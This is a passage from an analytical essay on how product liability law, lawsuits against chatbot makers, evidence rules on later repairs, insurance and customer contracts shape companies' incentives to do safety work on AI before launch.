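Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a company that fails to meet them could be fined, and people injured by its product could win compensation more easily.

### Design-defect claims in the United States

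American plaintiffs are suing chatbot makers under product liability law that predates chatbots. In a design-defect claim, they argue that the product's design was dangerous, even though it worked as the company intended. They often add claims of negligence or failure to warn users. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one family's design-defect and failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI over GPT-4o.

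On 3 February 2026, an order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought related suits together before one court. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported twelve suits, in which the plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had rushed its launch without adequate safety testing. By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years.

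A company's liability for harm caused by its chatbot depends largely on whether the chatbot is legally a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it is unclear whether they will apply strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to language models. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

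California courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In one case, the court decided they weren't, and the plaintiffs won on negligence instead, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A chatbot maker could likewise defeat the product claim and still have to pay damages. It may also have fewer defences than a social network. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected chatbot makers' attempts to use Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

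OpenAI disputes that its product caused the harm. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported that, in one case over a teenager's death, the company argued that his misuse of ChatGPT was responsible. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another wrongful death suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling depended on how far the case overlapped with others in state court, so it is little evidence of whether the plaintiffs will win. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December) described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

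State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Those eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Oregon followed in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

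A company can reduce the risk of a design-defect claim by making its product safer. It can reduce the risk of a misleading-promise claim in the same way, or by promising less, which does not help the people using the product.

### Repairs as proof of fault

A company facing lawsuits may worry that adding a safeguard will look like an admission that the product needed one. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a measure the company took after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs.

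A plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company denies it. The rule also doesn't cover repairs made before the injury, so if the airline adds a medical filter in May and a passenger is harmed in June, the passenger's lawyers can use the filter as evidence.

California's state courts, which are hearing many of the ChatGPT cases, protect companies less. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in strict liability cases can use later repairs as evidence. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer wouldn't leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of a repair out of court. That argument seems strong for a chatbot with millions of users, but weaker for a small company facing one large claim. Because the exception applies only to strict liability,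 the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could affect whether plaintiffs can use later safety changes as evidence.

Rule 407 doesn't protect a hazard analysis written before launch. If the airline's team listed dangerous medical advice as a hazard and the airline launched without a filter, that list could become the passenger's best evidence. The states suing OpenAI already cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of the dangers. Ignorance is a poor defence against a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on what the company knew, but some managers may still conclude that it is safer not to write hazards down.

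### Insurers and buyers

Insurers that have to pay for failures have a reason to demand early safety work. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun covering losses from faulty AI tools through the start-up Armilla. A policy could pay out, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. To claim on such a policy, a company needs a reliable measurement of accuracy from the start.

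Later that year, the same newspaper reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies. An exclusion leaves the policyholder with the loss, which may encourage a large company to do more early safety work but may only bankrupt a small one. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent failures if a company pays the same premium whatever it does. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers often do little to make their customers safer.

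Contracts can have a more direct effect. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI services. Customers who build their own products on its models qualify only if they use certain safeguards and test for infringing output. The promise gives a product team a financial reason to do that work before launch, although it covers only copyright.

A buyer's influence depends on its bargaining power. O'Brien and colleagues noted that developers' accounts of data filtering lack precise details, which suggests that large customers hadn't made publishing them a condition of sale. A contract can also move losses away from the company best placed to prevent them. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. Under the EU directive, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but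 the directive doesn't cover financial losses. If the airline's supplier refuses to cover such losses, the airline has to include them in its own *L* when it decides how much testing to do before launch.
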